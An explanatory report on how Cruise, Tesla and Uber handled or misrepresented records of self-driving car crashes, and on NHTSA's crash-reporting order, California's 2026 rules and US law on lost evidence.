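Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulators asked about it, but nobody planned to raise it first.

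Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience learned on 3 October:

| Audience | What they saw | Whether the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit the woman | No; Cruise told them the car came to a "complete stop" |
| Mayor's Office | The full video, played twice over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA | Part of the full video during the meeting; the whole file that afternoon | No |
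| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| CPUC | No video; Cruise says it offered one, and the CPUC's analyst denies this | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, played as many as six times | Yes, because officials noticed the movement and asked |

In the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. On one attempt he paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Either Wood or a regulator then remarked that a car should never move while a person is under it. The remark was probably about keeping the car still while firefighters freed the woman. But the regulators had not clearly seen the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had moved with her under it. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer, told a colleague afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", although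 the video had cut out before the car moved again.

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who discussed the point with Quinn Emanuel said Wood had played the full video. But they also described connection problems, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive. Wood may have mentioned that the car went into a "minimal risk condition", a regulatory term for a safe stop. A DMV official might have understood from this that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a woman was trapped under it.

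At the last meeting of the day, the video played smoothly, and a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise confirmed that it had. This suggests that Cruise's plan could have worked with a better connection. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". Cruise knew by then that the video had failed during its meeting with NHTSA, but nobody went back to tell the agency what it had missed.

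### The written reports

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, an omission that a bad internet connection cannot explain. The agency's order requires details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the report. Rubenstein, who did know, suggested changes but did not add the dragging. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the report had to cover only the collision, but the law firm rejected that reading.

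The paralegal filed the second report on 10 October without any lawyer reviewing it. It stated that there were "no updates". Only the third, filed on 3 November after General Motors had pressed Cruise, disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward.

By then the dragging was public. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had told a Forbes reporter about it, and the reporter asked Cruise about it on 5 October. Cruise decided not to respond, and Forbes published the story the next day.

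The DMV asked for the full nine-camera video on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed the agency a longer version from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the movement most clearly. According to Cruise employees, a DMV official objected that this was "not the video we saw" and asked for the nine-camera view. Cruise uploaded the full video that day. The official's objection somewhat supports Cruise's claim that it had played the full video on 3 October, but not the idea that the officials had watched it to the end. On 16 October, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused the company of misleading them.

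The delay mattered for safety as well as trust. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they fixed how its cars detected people near or under them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Regulators who didn't know about the dragging had no chance to question that decision.

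### Did Cruise intend to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

The best argument for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of their meeting and showed it to city officials the same afternoon. Hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when other agencies had the evidence. The DMV did learn about it from another agency.

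Some employees also appear to have been glad the DMV had missed it. One interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the meeting had said something like "we dodged a bullet". These accounts are mostly second-hand, and being relieved afterwards is different from planning to deceive. But an employee who was relieved must have realised that the DMV did not know, and still did not tell the agency.

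The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. But it had access to more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and its report harshly criticizes its clients. "Did not establish" is a weaker statement than "established that they did not".

The finding about intent covers only Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the evidence about the press is worse for the company. Its leaders knew about the dragging, discussed whether to correct the public statement and chose not to. The vice president of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if that is right, it would only justify saying nothing, but Cruise kept giving the press a sentence that its senior press staff knew was false.

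### What it cost Cruise

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It also developed an update that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October.

Vogt left, and so did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Cruise said nine others followed in December, including leaders in its legal, government affairs and safety teams. The company also cut 24% of its workforce. It offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle allegations that it had withheld information and misled the public, and the commission eventually approved a penalty of $112,500.

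In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms. This admission of intent goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding, but no jury tested the evidence for it, and companies have reasons to settle even when they would win at trial.

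General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath probably contributed, because the suspension had set Cruise back more than a year in its home market. But nobody can say how long General Motors would have kept funding the business without them.

### The crash file that Tesla could not find

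On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui traced the data through court records for the Washington Post. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" that included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do, but the data stayed on the chip.

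About two months later, David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's lead investigator, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. One computer ran the centre screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the visit. Switching the computer on can start a software update, which might have overwritten the snapshot.

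Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Their lawyers tried for years to get the snapshot, but Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024, while preparing for trial without it, the lawyers recovered the two computers, which the Highway Patrol had kept.

Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would suggest the same thing if he wanted to destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy. In October 2024, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the snapshot within minutes. He also found, next to it, confirmation that Tesla had received the file in 2019.

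### How Tesla explained it

Tesla told the jury that it did not think it had the data and later found that it did. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "perfect storm". Fortune (2025) also reported Tesla's position that it had made a mistake and had not acted deliberately.

It is still unclear what happened to Tesla's own copy. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the company's central database, but Tesla said in court that it had the data on its servers all along. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data were neither deleted nor corrupted. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies.

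Smith also argued that Tesla would never have hidden the file, because it helped the company's case. He said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs used the same data to make a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had still planned a path straight through them.

A rough calculation shows why the file was useful to both sides. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. A driver who noticed the SUV only when the software did, and who took 1.5 seconds to react, would barely have begun to brake. But an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road earlier. Software can react in less than 1.5 seconds, and if the car had braked hard as soon as it detected the SUV, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have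 hit the SUV at about 15 mph.

Tesla's argument about motive is weaker than it sounds, because the file also contained damaging evidence. That doesn't prove Tesla hid the data, and the judge, Beth Bloom, did not find "sufficient evidence" that the company's failure to produce it was intentional. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. Their lawyers still believe that Tesla acted deliberately.

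### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.5 million. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the punitive damages at $200 million, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had admitted he was distracted and had settled separately.

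The jury had to decide whether Tesla's design and warnings contributed to the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for, and that the car had failed to warn McGee about what was ahead. Tesla replied that the car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. One of the warnings was that the cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

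How much the missing file influenced the jury is disputed. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, according to Tesla's motion, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla asked for a new trial partly for this reason, quoting the plaintiffs' main liability expert, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded the plaintiffs damages because of Tesla's "cover up" of data. But she was not on the jury, and the verdict against Tesla's product does not establish that the company hid evidence.

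In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July and listed the case as pending that summer.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also backed Tesla. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026), relaying Electrek's coverage, reports that the three asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. On the current figures, that limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. In its motion to Bloom, Tesla had argued that the Constitution allowed punitive damages no larger than the compensatory damages, which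 would make the total about $85 million.

### Uber's red light

In December 2016, on the day Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi's dashcam filmed one of the company's test cars running a red light without causing a crash. Uber blamed human error and suspended the driver.

The New York Times reported in February 2017 that the Uber car had been driving itself when it went through the light. It cited two unnamed employees and internal documents, which also showed that Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area. If the report is right, Uber's explanation of "human error" was true only in that the test driver should have stopped the car and did not. The public would have taken it to mean that a person had driven through the light.

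### Omission, loss and false attribution

Cruise left something out, Tesla lost track of a file, and Uber reportedly blamed a person for what its software did. Each calls for a different remedy. An omission like Cruise's can be corrected quickly if outsiders see the complete record, as San Francisco's officials did with the video. A lost file can be recovered only if another copy survives, and Tesla's did because the police had kept the car's computer for five years. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a crash today.

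A false attribution can go uncorrected even when there is good video. The dashcam showed Uber's car going through the light, but not whether a person or the software was driving, so the correction depended on employees who were willing to talk to a reporter.

These cases cannot show how often companies mislead the public, because they became known through outsiders who had the evidence or insiders who leaked it. The list does not include companies that hid a record successfully or companies that reported every crash honestly.

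These cases are also a poor guide to whether the account of another crash is accurate, even when the same company is involved. Tesla mishandled the Key Largo data, but the NTSB's preliminary findings supported its account of the accelerator in the Katy crash. Cruise's conduct in 2023 is not evidence about what Waymo's test driver did in Echo Park.

Withholding a record also doesn't prove that the software was mainly to blame. San Francisco police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" for the crash that injured the pedestrian, and the Florida jury assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility. Cruise was right that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, and Cruise's full video would have proved that too.

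## What must companies report, and how much can outsiders check?

NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. Cruise paid a federal penalty for leaving facts out of these reports. Waymo's account of its Echo Park crash and Tesla's accounts of its robotaxi crashes also reached the public through SGO reports.

NHTSA first issued the order in 2021 because its older reporting system provided too little information. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the older "early warning" reports arrive only once a quarter, cover deaths and injuries only when someone blames a defect, and don't identify vehicles with automation. The order fills those gaps, but companies still write the reports themselves.

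### Which crashes count

The Third Amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, applies only to the 106 companies that NHTSA currently names. They include carmakers such as Ford and Honda, self-driving developers such as Nuro and May Mobility, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report.

NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. When a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the robotaxi is involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash.

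The automation must also have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. "Engaged" here includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if it did not turn on. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 30 seconds allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the automation is on.

The deadline depends on the type of system and the result of the crash:

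| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (ADS) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, but none of the above happens | Five days | No report |
| Property damage will probably exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage is $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
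| Damage is $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

"Vulnerable road users" include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. The injured person can be someone outside the company's car, and the air bag or towed vehicle can be someone else's.

Earlier versions of the order covered more crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for dropping Level 2 crashes in which towing was the only trigger. If a driver using Level 2 assistance now hits a parked van hard enough to disable the car, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it unless an air bag deploys or someone goes to hospital. For ADS cars, NHTSA dropped many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the car because, in its experience, they rarely reveal a defect. That is reasonable for an agency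 looking for defects, but it means crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

### When the clock starts

The five-day deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which may be long after the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. An allegation is enough to require a report, so filing one doesn't mean the company agrees with the facts in it. If the company later learns something materially different about a crash subject to this deadline, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

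Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The agency also found that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

The extra days give a company's lawyers more time to shape the account, but they also give its engineers more time to find out what happened. A short deadline alone doesn't make companies candid. When Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company's first report left out the dragging, even though the one-day deadline was in force.

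### Who does the verifying?

The report form has one entry for the type of automation and another for its "engagement status". Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a searchable copy of part of the federal data, lists the status of a Waymo that crashed in Austin in September 2025 as "Verified Engaged". The company did the verifying, though a reader could easily think NHTSA had. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency publishes what companies submit, apart from redactions and five administrative entries.

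The order also makes Waymo's "Verified Not Engaged" entry for Echo Park more puzzling. If the software had been off for the full 30 seconds before the crash, Waymo wouldn't have had to file a report. Either the entry describes the moment of impact, which fits the narrative better, or Waymo reported a crash it didn't have to report.

### One crash, from the street to the database

A minor Tesla crash shows how a report reaches the public. In October 2025, one of the company's robotaxis in Austin turned left onto a residential street. According to Tesla's narrative, relayed by Electrek, the car's side mirror then touched the hitch of a dump trailer sticking out into the street. The car was going 18 mph, and the crash caused only property damage.

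Tesla had to report the crash, however cheap the mirror was, because the car had hit an object with its ADS engaged. If Tesla learned of the crash that month and no vehicle needed towing, the report was due on Monday 17 November, because the usual deadline, the 15th, fell on a Saturday.

| Step | Who has the information | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror hits the hitch | Tesla has the car's data; the trailer's owner or a neighbour may have damage or video | The car's path and the contact |
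| Tesla decides whether to report | Tesla | Very little, though anyone who knows of the crash can tell NHTSA |
| Tesla writes the report | Tesla | Nothing yet |
| NHTSA reviews it | Tesla and NHTSA | NHTSA can demand logs and video |
| NHTSA publishes it | Everyone, apart from the redactions | Whether it matches local video, police records or news coverage |

NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of a company's staff time, with an engineer spending an hour and an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer spending 20 minutes each. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It estimates that an analyst can review three quarters of them in about 15 minutes each, which comes to roughly 1,800 hours, or less than one full-time job. In 15 minutes, an analyst can notice a worrying crash or an obvious contradiction but can't reconstruct who was driving.

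The form helps an investigator decide what to ask for. The California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which reuses the federal fields, has entries for how the company learned of the crash and which records exist, such as EDR data, telematics, video or a police report. If a company ticks "video" and its narrative seems odd, NHTSA knows there is footage to request. NHTSA can also inspect the car and the scene, or open a defect investigation.

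Members of the public can check a published report only against evidence they already have, and they first have to work out which report describes the crash. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. The Echo Park crash was easy to match because local television had covered it. A minor crash without news coverage, such as a mirror touching a trailer, would be harder to match, even for a neighbour who had it on video.

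Companies usually don't update a report after filing it. NHTSA expects updates for only 4% of five-day ADS reports and 9% of Level 2 reports. For less serious crashes like the one with the trailer, the order tells companies to correct errors but doesn't require them to update the report when they learn more.

### What companies may keep confidential

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold its answers in three fields:

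- the version of the automation
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automation is designed to work
- the crash narrative, a free-text account of what happened

An outsider could use the software version to see whether crashes became more common after an update. The operational design domain (ODD) entry can show that a system was running somewhere it wasn't designed for, which was one of the plaintiffs' complaints about Autopilot in the Key Largo case. The narrative may be the only place where a company explains a handover between the software and a person.

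To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential and send NHTSA a separate request explaining why. The agency tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but once it receives a properly filed claim, it withholds the bracketed words until its chief counsel decides. A redaction in the database therefore doesn't mean that NHTSA has accepted the company's claim.

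NHTSA sees everything a company reports, but other authorities may not, because the agency says federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information even to state governments. While a confidentiality claim is in force, a state transport department that wants the full narrative has to get it from the company.

### How Tesla's 17 narratives became public

For most of a year, Tesla used the confidentiality process to withhold the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. Electrek found that no other ADS operator did this. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all published detailed accounts.

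In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claims. All 17 narratives became public, covering crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026. Sorted by what Tesla says happened, they look like this:

| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary Tesla | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Tesla | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and the Tesla hit it | 1 |
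| The software drove into a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote operator drove into a fixed object | 2 |

In about half of the crashes, someone else drove, rode or reversed into the Tesla. In one, a city bus turning right sideswiped a Tesla that was waiting at a red light. The worst injury occurred when an SUV hit a Tesla from behind as the Tesla crept forward at 2 mph. The safety monitor later reported pain and went for a medical evaluation.

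The software looks worse in the six crashes where it hit something. Besides the trailer hitch, the cars hit a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a wooden electrical pole, a parked tow truck and two curbs. One of the curb crashes may not have been the software's fault, because uneven pavement had already punctured the car's tyre. Electrek took these crashes as a sign that the software has trouble with small or unusual obstacles, particularly in reverse. That is plausible, but six minor crashes are a small sample.

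While the narratives were redacted, readers could still see the month, the speed and what the car had hit. An entry listing an SUV and a speed of 0 mph suggested that the Tesla had been standing still, but an entry listing a metal fence and a speed of 8 mph did not show that a remote operator had been driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* opened with the two remote-operator crashes, which the public could not previously have identified from the federal data.

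The published narratives are still Tesla's own descriptions, and nobody has released the video that would confirm them. But they are specific enough for other people to contradict. The bus driver, the bus company and anyone with footage of the junction can now say whether the Tesla was waiting at a red light.

### Is there a good case for confidentiality?

Tesla had argued that publication would cause it financial harm, because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. The argument has some basis, since a narrative may describe what the software detected and why it chose a particular path. In one narrative, for example, Waymo explained that its van had stopped in Echo Park because of vegetation. A rival's engineers might learn something from a few hundred such accounts.

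The order already lets companies protect confidential details by bracketing individual phrases. A competitor could probably learn little from a sentence about a truck hitting a stationary car at a stop sign. Tesla's rivals published their narratives and stayed in business, which makes serious financial harm from disclosure less likely. Companies also have a commercial interest in not looking bad, but that doesn't make a crash description a trade secret.

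Secrecy seems to have hurt Tesla in this case. While the narratives were redacted, readers could imagine the worst about each of the 17 crashes listed. Electrek, which had often criticised the redactions, later concluded that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault and called the delay "a self-inflicted wound".

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests consumer products, accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but it told NHTSA that the facts of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA similarly allows no confidentiality claims for the other fields on the form, since police reports and public databases usually contain the same kind of information. It also warns companies in advance that it does not promise secrecy. This warning has a legal purpose, because the Supreme Court decision that NHTSA cites, *Food Marketing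 Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), protected business information that a company had kept private and that the government had promised not to release.

NHTSA kept the three exceptions in May 2026 and promised only to keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. Another company could therefore still do what Tesla did, at least until the agency ruled on that company's confidentiality claims.

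### Crashes that the company does not hear about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators watch their own fleets closely, so they usually learn of a crash quickly. Level 2 systems are mostly in private cars, and some of those cars send the manufacturer little or no data after a crash. The manufacturer may then learn of the crash only if a customer complains, and the customer may not mention that the automation was on.

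Consumer Reports points to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash, described earlier, from a social media post two weeks after the crash. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but the NTSB found that it had not designed them to transmit crash data.

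The order did not require Ford to report crashes it hadn't heard of, which gives companies a reason not to look for them. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives data from nearly all its cars and learns of 95. The other relies on complaints and learns of 30. The first will seem about three times as dangerous, only because it detects more of its crashes.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to identify crashes if they have the technical ability to do so. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That is true, but it doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about companies that could collect the information but choose not to. Under NHTSA's guidance, a company that has filed a report doesn't have to look for further details.

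Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Fifty crashes would be alarming over 1 million miles but not over 100 million, and the federal files would look the same in both cases. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage to the reporting requirements. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation, but that doesn't help readers who have only the public files.

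NHTSA's order also doesn't require companies to report near misses, such as when a safety monitor grabs the wheel and avoids a cyclist by an inch. The agency decided that requiring these reports would burden companies too much.

### Why NHTSA kept the order as it was

The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve the order's paperwork requirements. The agency asked for public comments in March 2026 and received 14. Most supported another three years of reporting, and many proposed changes. On 26 May NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and send OMB the request for approval.

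Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report, such as "cryptographic audit ledgers", which are similar to the tamper-evident logs described earlier. NHTSA refused, saying that design standards for vehicles were outside the scope of a reporting order, that verification would delay the reports and add to the burden, and that it already investigates some crashes without relying on the company's word. It also compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints to find crashes that companies have left out.

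The point about scope is fair, since a rule on what cars must record needs a proper rulemaking. The point about delay is weaker, because a company could send NHTSA the fingerprint of its crash log with or before its first report. Nobody would have to examine the log at that stage.

The main safeguard against a false report is currently the threat of punishment. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was roughly 1% of that maximum. A penalty deters only if someone is likely to discover the omission. Cruise's omission was easier to discover because other agencies had seen the video.

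The legal status of the paperwork approval is somewhat uncertain. OMB had last granted it for three years on 6 March 2023. NHTSA's March notice, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), called the approval current, but by May the agency was asking OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" collection, which suggests it had lapsed. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. Companies kept reporting anyway, and Tesla's filings include its Dallas crash in August 2026.

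NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would make the reporting duty more secure than it is under an order that expires in 2028. At the time of the request, no federal statute required the same reporting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) told the agency in April that the order was the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

### California's 2026 rules

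NHTSA would like states to align their reporting requirements with its own, and California has largely done so for collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. The collision template that accompanied the December 2025 version of those rules uses the federal fields and refers companies to NHTSA's definitions.

This makes it easier to match a state report with a federal one and notice whether a company has told the two agencies different things. The template also copies the federal option to mark the narrative as confidential.

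California requires companies to report more about events that aren't crashes than NHTSA does, including system failures, which are malfunctions that stop the software from driving reliably. A car that breaks down in a junction and blocks traffic without hitting anything may never appear in the federal data. It can appear in California's records, although the company still writes the report.

Police can now create their own record when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. Officers used to have no clear way to cite a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law that took effect in July 2026, they can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer, which generally has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The notice isn't a fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit.

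These notices are valuable evidence because the company doesn't write them. If an officer sees a robotaxi run a red light, the DMV can compare the officer's description with the company's. The DMV would still need the company's logs to find out why the car ran the light.

The state has also set deadlines for emergencies. A company must answer a call from police or firefighters within 30 seconds. If officials tell it to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. The deadlines are meant to keep robotaxis out of the way of fire engines, but they also make some company claims easy to check, because a fire department has its own record of when it called.

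When a report leaves something out, the DMV can demand more information from the company. It also has leverage that NHTSA lacks, because a robotaxi company needs the DMV's permission to operate in California. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the 2023 crash, while the federal penalty came almost a year after it.

The public sees less than the DMV does. The department posts companies' collision reports online, including Waymo's signed account of the Echo Park collision. It doesn't routinely post the logs, videos and letters that a company sends in answer to its questions, and a company may go to court to keep them private. In 2022 Waymo obtained a court order that stopped the DMV from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application and related correspondence, which the company said contained trade secrets.

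## Who has to prove what when records are missing or disputed?

An injured person has to bring a claim to get compensation, because a company's report to a regulator doesn't provide any. A court has to decide that claim even if nobody can produce the record of who was driving. The result then depends largely on which side bears the risk of missing evidence.

In an invented motorway crash, a private car with a Level 3 automated driving system (ADS) hits Ruth's car from behind and injures her badly. The car's owner was in the driver's seat. Ruth says the software was driving and failed to brake. The manufacturer says the owner had taken over. The log of who had control should be in the car and on the manufacturer's server, but both copies are missing.

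If the owner was driving, Ruth can claim against him and his insurer for negligence. To claim against the manufacturer, she generally has to show that its product was defective and that the defect caused the crash. Whom she can claim against can matter a lot in the United States, where many drivers have too little insurance to pay for a serious injury.

The person who brings a claim usually bears the burden of proof, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, if Ruth sues both the owner and the manufacturer, and the court thinks the owner and the software are equally likely to have been driving, she could lose against both.

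### When is a missing log evidence?

Suppose the remaining evidence leaves a judge 45% sure that the software was driving. Ruth needs more than 50%, so she loses unless the log's disappearance counts in her favor.

Whether it should count depends on why logs disappear. If the manufacturer accidentally loses 5% of its logs, whatever they contain, the loss tells the judge nothing and the figure stays at 45%. But suppose the manufacturer also destroys some of the logs that would hurt it, so that 20% of those disappear. The probability that the software was driving is then:

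(0.45 × 0.20) / (0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.05) = 0.77

Judges don't calculate like this, but the example shows why a deliberate loss is much better evidence than an accidental one. One can also argue for penalising accidental losses, because a company that suffers nothing when it loses a log has little reason to look after the next one, and Ruth could not have prevented the loss.

### United States

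Once Ruth has sued in a US federal court, she can demand relevant data from the manufacturer, a process called discovery. She can also subpoena others outside the lawsuit, such as the owner's insurer. Her demands must be proportionate to the case. If the manufacturer refuses, a judge can order it to comply. The judge can also restrict who sees the manufacturer's trade secrets.

Discovery only helps if the log still exists. A company doesn't have to keep every log indefinitely, but it must preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. According to *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*, it may then have to suspend routine deletion as part of a "litigation hold". A serious crash may create this duty. After a milder one, the manufacturer could argue that it had no reason to expect a claim until Ruth's lawyer wrote.

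Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what happens if electronic data is lost. Ruth has to get past three conditions:

1. The manufacturer should have preserved the log because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one.
2. It lost the log because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Further discovery cannot restore or replace the log.

If the loss also harmed Ruth's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" (quoted in Taft, *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)*), which might include letting her tell the jury about the missing log. But the court can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the log would have hurt the manufacturer, only if the manufacturer acted with specific intent to deprive her of the evidence (Allman, 2024). If it did, the judge may presume that the log was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must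 do so, or even decide the case against the manufacturer.

Ruth's remedy therefore depends on why the log was lost. If the car overwrote it before the manufacturer had any reason to expect a lawsuit, she gets nothing under the rule. If an engineer forgot to suspend automatic deletion after her lawyer's letter arrived, she may get a modest remedy but no adverse inference. If someone deleted the log to keep it from her, she can get the inference, but she has to prove the motive, which is hard. In the Key Largo case, the judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld its crash file intentionally.

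Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that lost evidence through negligence alone. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, explains that the new rule ended this for electronic data but left the law on physical evidence unchanged. A company that carelessly crushes a car could therefore face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly deletes the car's log. If the log was on a computer inside the crushed car, the two sides could argue about which rule applies.

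State courts have their own rules, and some are more generous to injured people. In federal court, Rule 37(e) overrides state law on these measures. But according to the official committee note reproduced by e-Discovery Team, it doesn't prevent a separate claim for destroying evidence where state law allows one.

### Why Ruth has to act early

Ruth doesn't own the car that hit her, so she can't put it in storage herself. If the owner's insurer decides the car would cost too much to repair, it may take the wreck and sell it for parts. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on vehicle data, said in a webinar covered by Insurance Journal that he had seen parts from such cars end up "strewn all over North America". He advised Tesla owners to ask their insurers to put a wrecked car on hold.

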